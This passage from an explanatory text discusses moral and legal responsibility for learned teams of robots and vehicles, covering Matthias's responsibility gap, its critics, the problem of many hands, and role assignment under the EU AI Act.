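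The rules also require a vehicle in an emergency to reach a "safe condition" without human help. The commission wanted common definitions of that condition. After the stoppages in Wuhan, those definitions would also have to cover a whole fleet stopping at once.

In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles. They called for less opaque algorithms and distinguished several meanings of responsibility: having duties in advance, taking those duties seriously, explaining what happened, deserving blame and paying compensation. These distinctions are useful for teams of trained agents because different parties can hold different responsibilities. A system integrator may owe an explanation for a collision even if it deserves no blame, and an insurer may pay compensation without owing an explanation or deserving blame.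 The recommendations guide lawmakers and developers but are not binding, and they do not set out how to test a team.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly take the blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias presented the best-known version of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It can be set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only with enough knowledge of what would happen and enough control over it.
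2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines can meet this condition, because the machines follow rules that people wrote and can inspect.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
4. They therefore do not meet the condition for some of the machine's actions.
5. The machine is not a morally responsible agent either.

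Nobody is therefore responsible for those actions. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

The third premise is strongest for a team that keeps learning, because each agent adapts to the others. It is weaker for a frozen policy, since engineers decide when to stop training and can test the policy before release. But even a frozen policy is not predictable in every situation. For example, nobody can work out from the network's parameters what the signs on Interstate 24 will do in each kind of traffic.

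Critics mostly attack the step from the third premise to the fourth. A developer who can't predict a particular action may still be able to control the risk of harmful ones by choosing the reward, tests, guards and place of use. Suppose an integrator never tests what B does when A stops, and B later injures someone in that situation. Even though the integrator didn't foresee B's movement, it is responsible for releasing the team without that test, because it could have foreseen that robots stop. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide which responsibilities to attach to a new technology and can refuse to accept machines that nobody will take responsibility for.

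Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a related test in 2018. They hold that people have meaningful control over a system if it responds to relevant human reasons and if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A learned team could fail the second condition if one engineer understands the reward, another the simulator and a third the warehouse, but nobody understands how the robots behave together.

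### The problem of many hands

That case also illustrates the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 for government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. The problem does not depend on machine learning and can arise even when every part of a system is predictable.

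Suppose one company writes a reward without a penalty for close passes, another builds a simulator in which robots never stall, an integrator tests only complete teams, and an operator uses the robots in a narrow aisle. Together, these choices lead to an injury. Each may look reasonable to the people who made it, especially if they assume someone else has dealt with the danger. Control was divided among people who could have prevented the injury by sharing what they knew, whereas Matthias's argument is about cases where nobody had enough control.

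The usual remedy is to assign roles before deployment. The AI Act makes one provider responsible for assessing each high-risk system, and the business using it responsible for oversight. This works well if the whole team is one system, but if every robot is a separate system, each provider can fulfil its role and still no one is responsible for how the robots interact. A contract could close that gap by naming one company to approve every change to the team and giving it the authority to withdraw the team from service.

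Even when a role has been assigned, an accident may be no one's fault. An integrator may test thoroughly, disclose the remaining risk, and release a policy that one day makes A swing out of the aisle. Engineers accept similar risks with bridges and medicines. The integrator can still be required to explain what it tested, why it considered the remaining risk acceptable, and what it will change before the robots run again.
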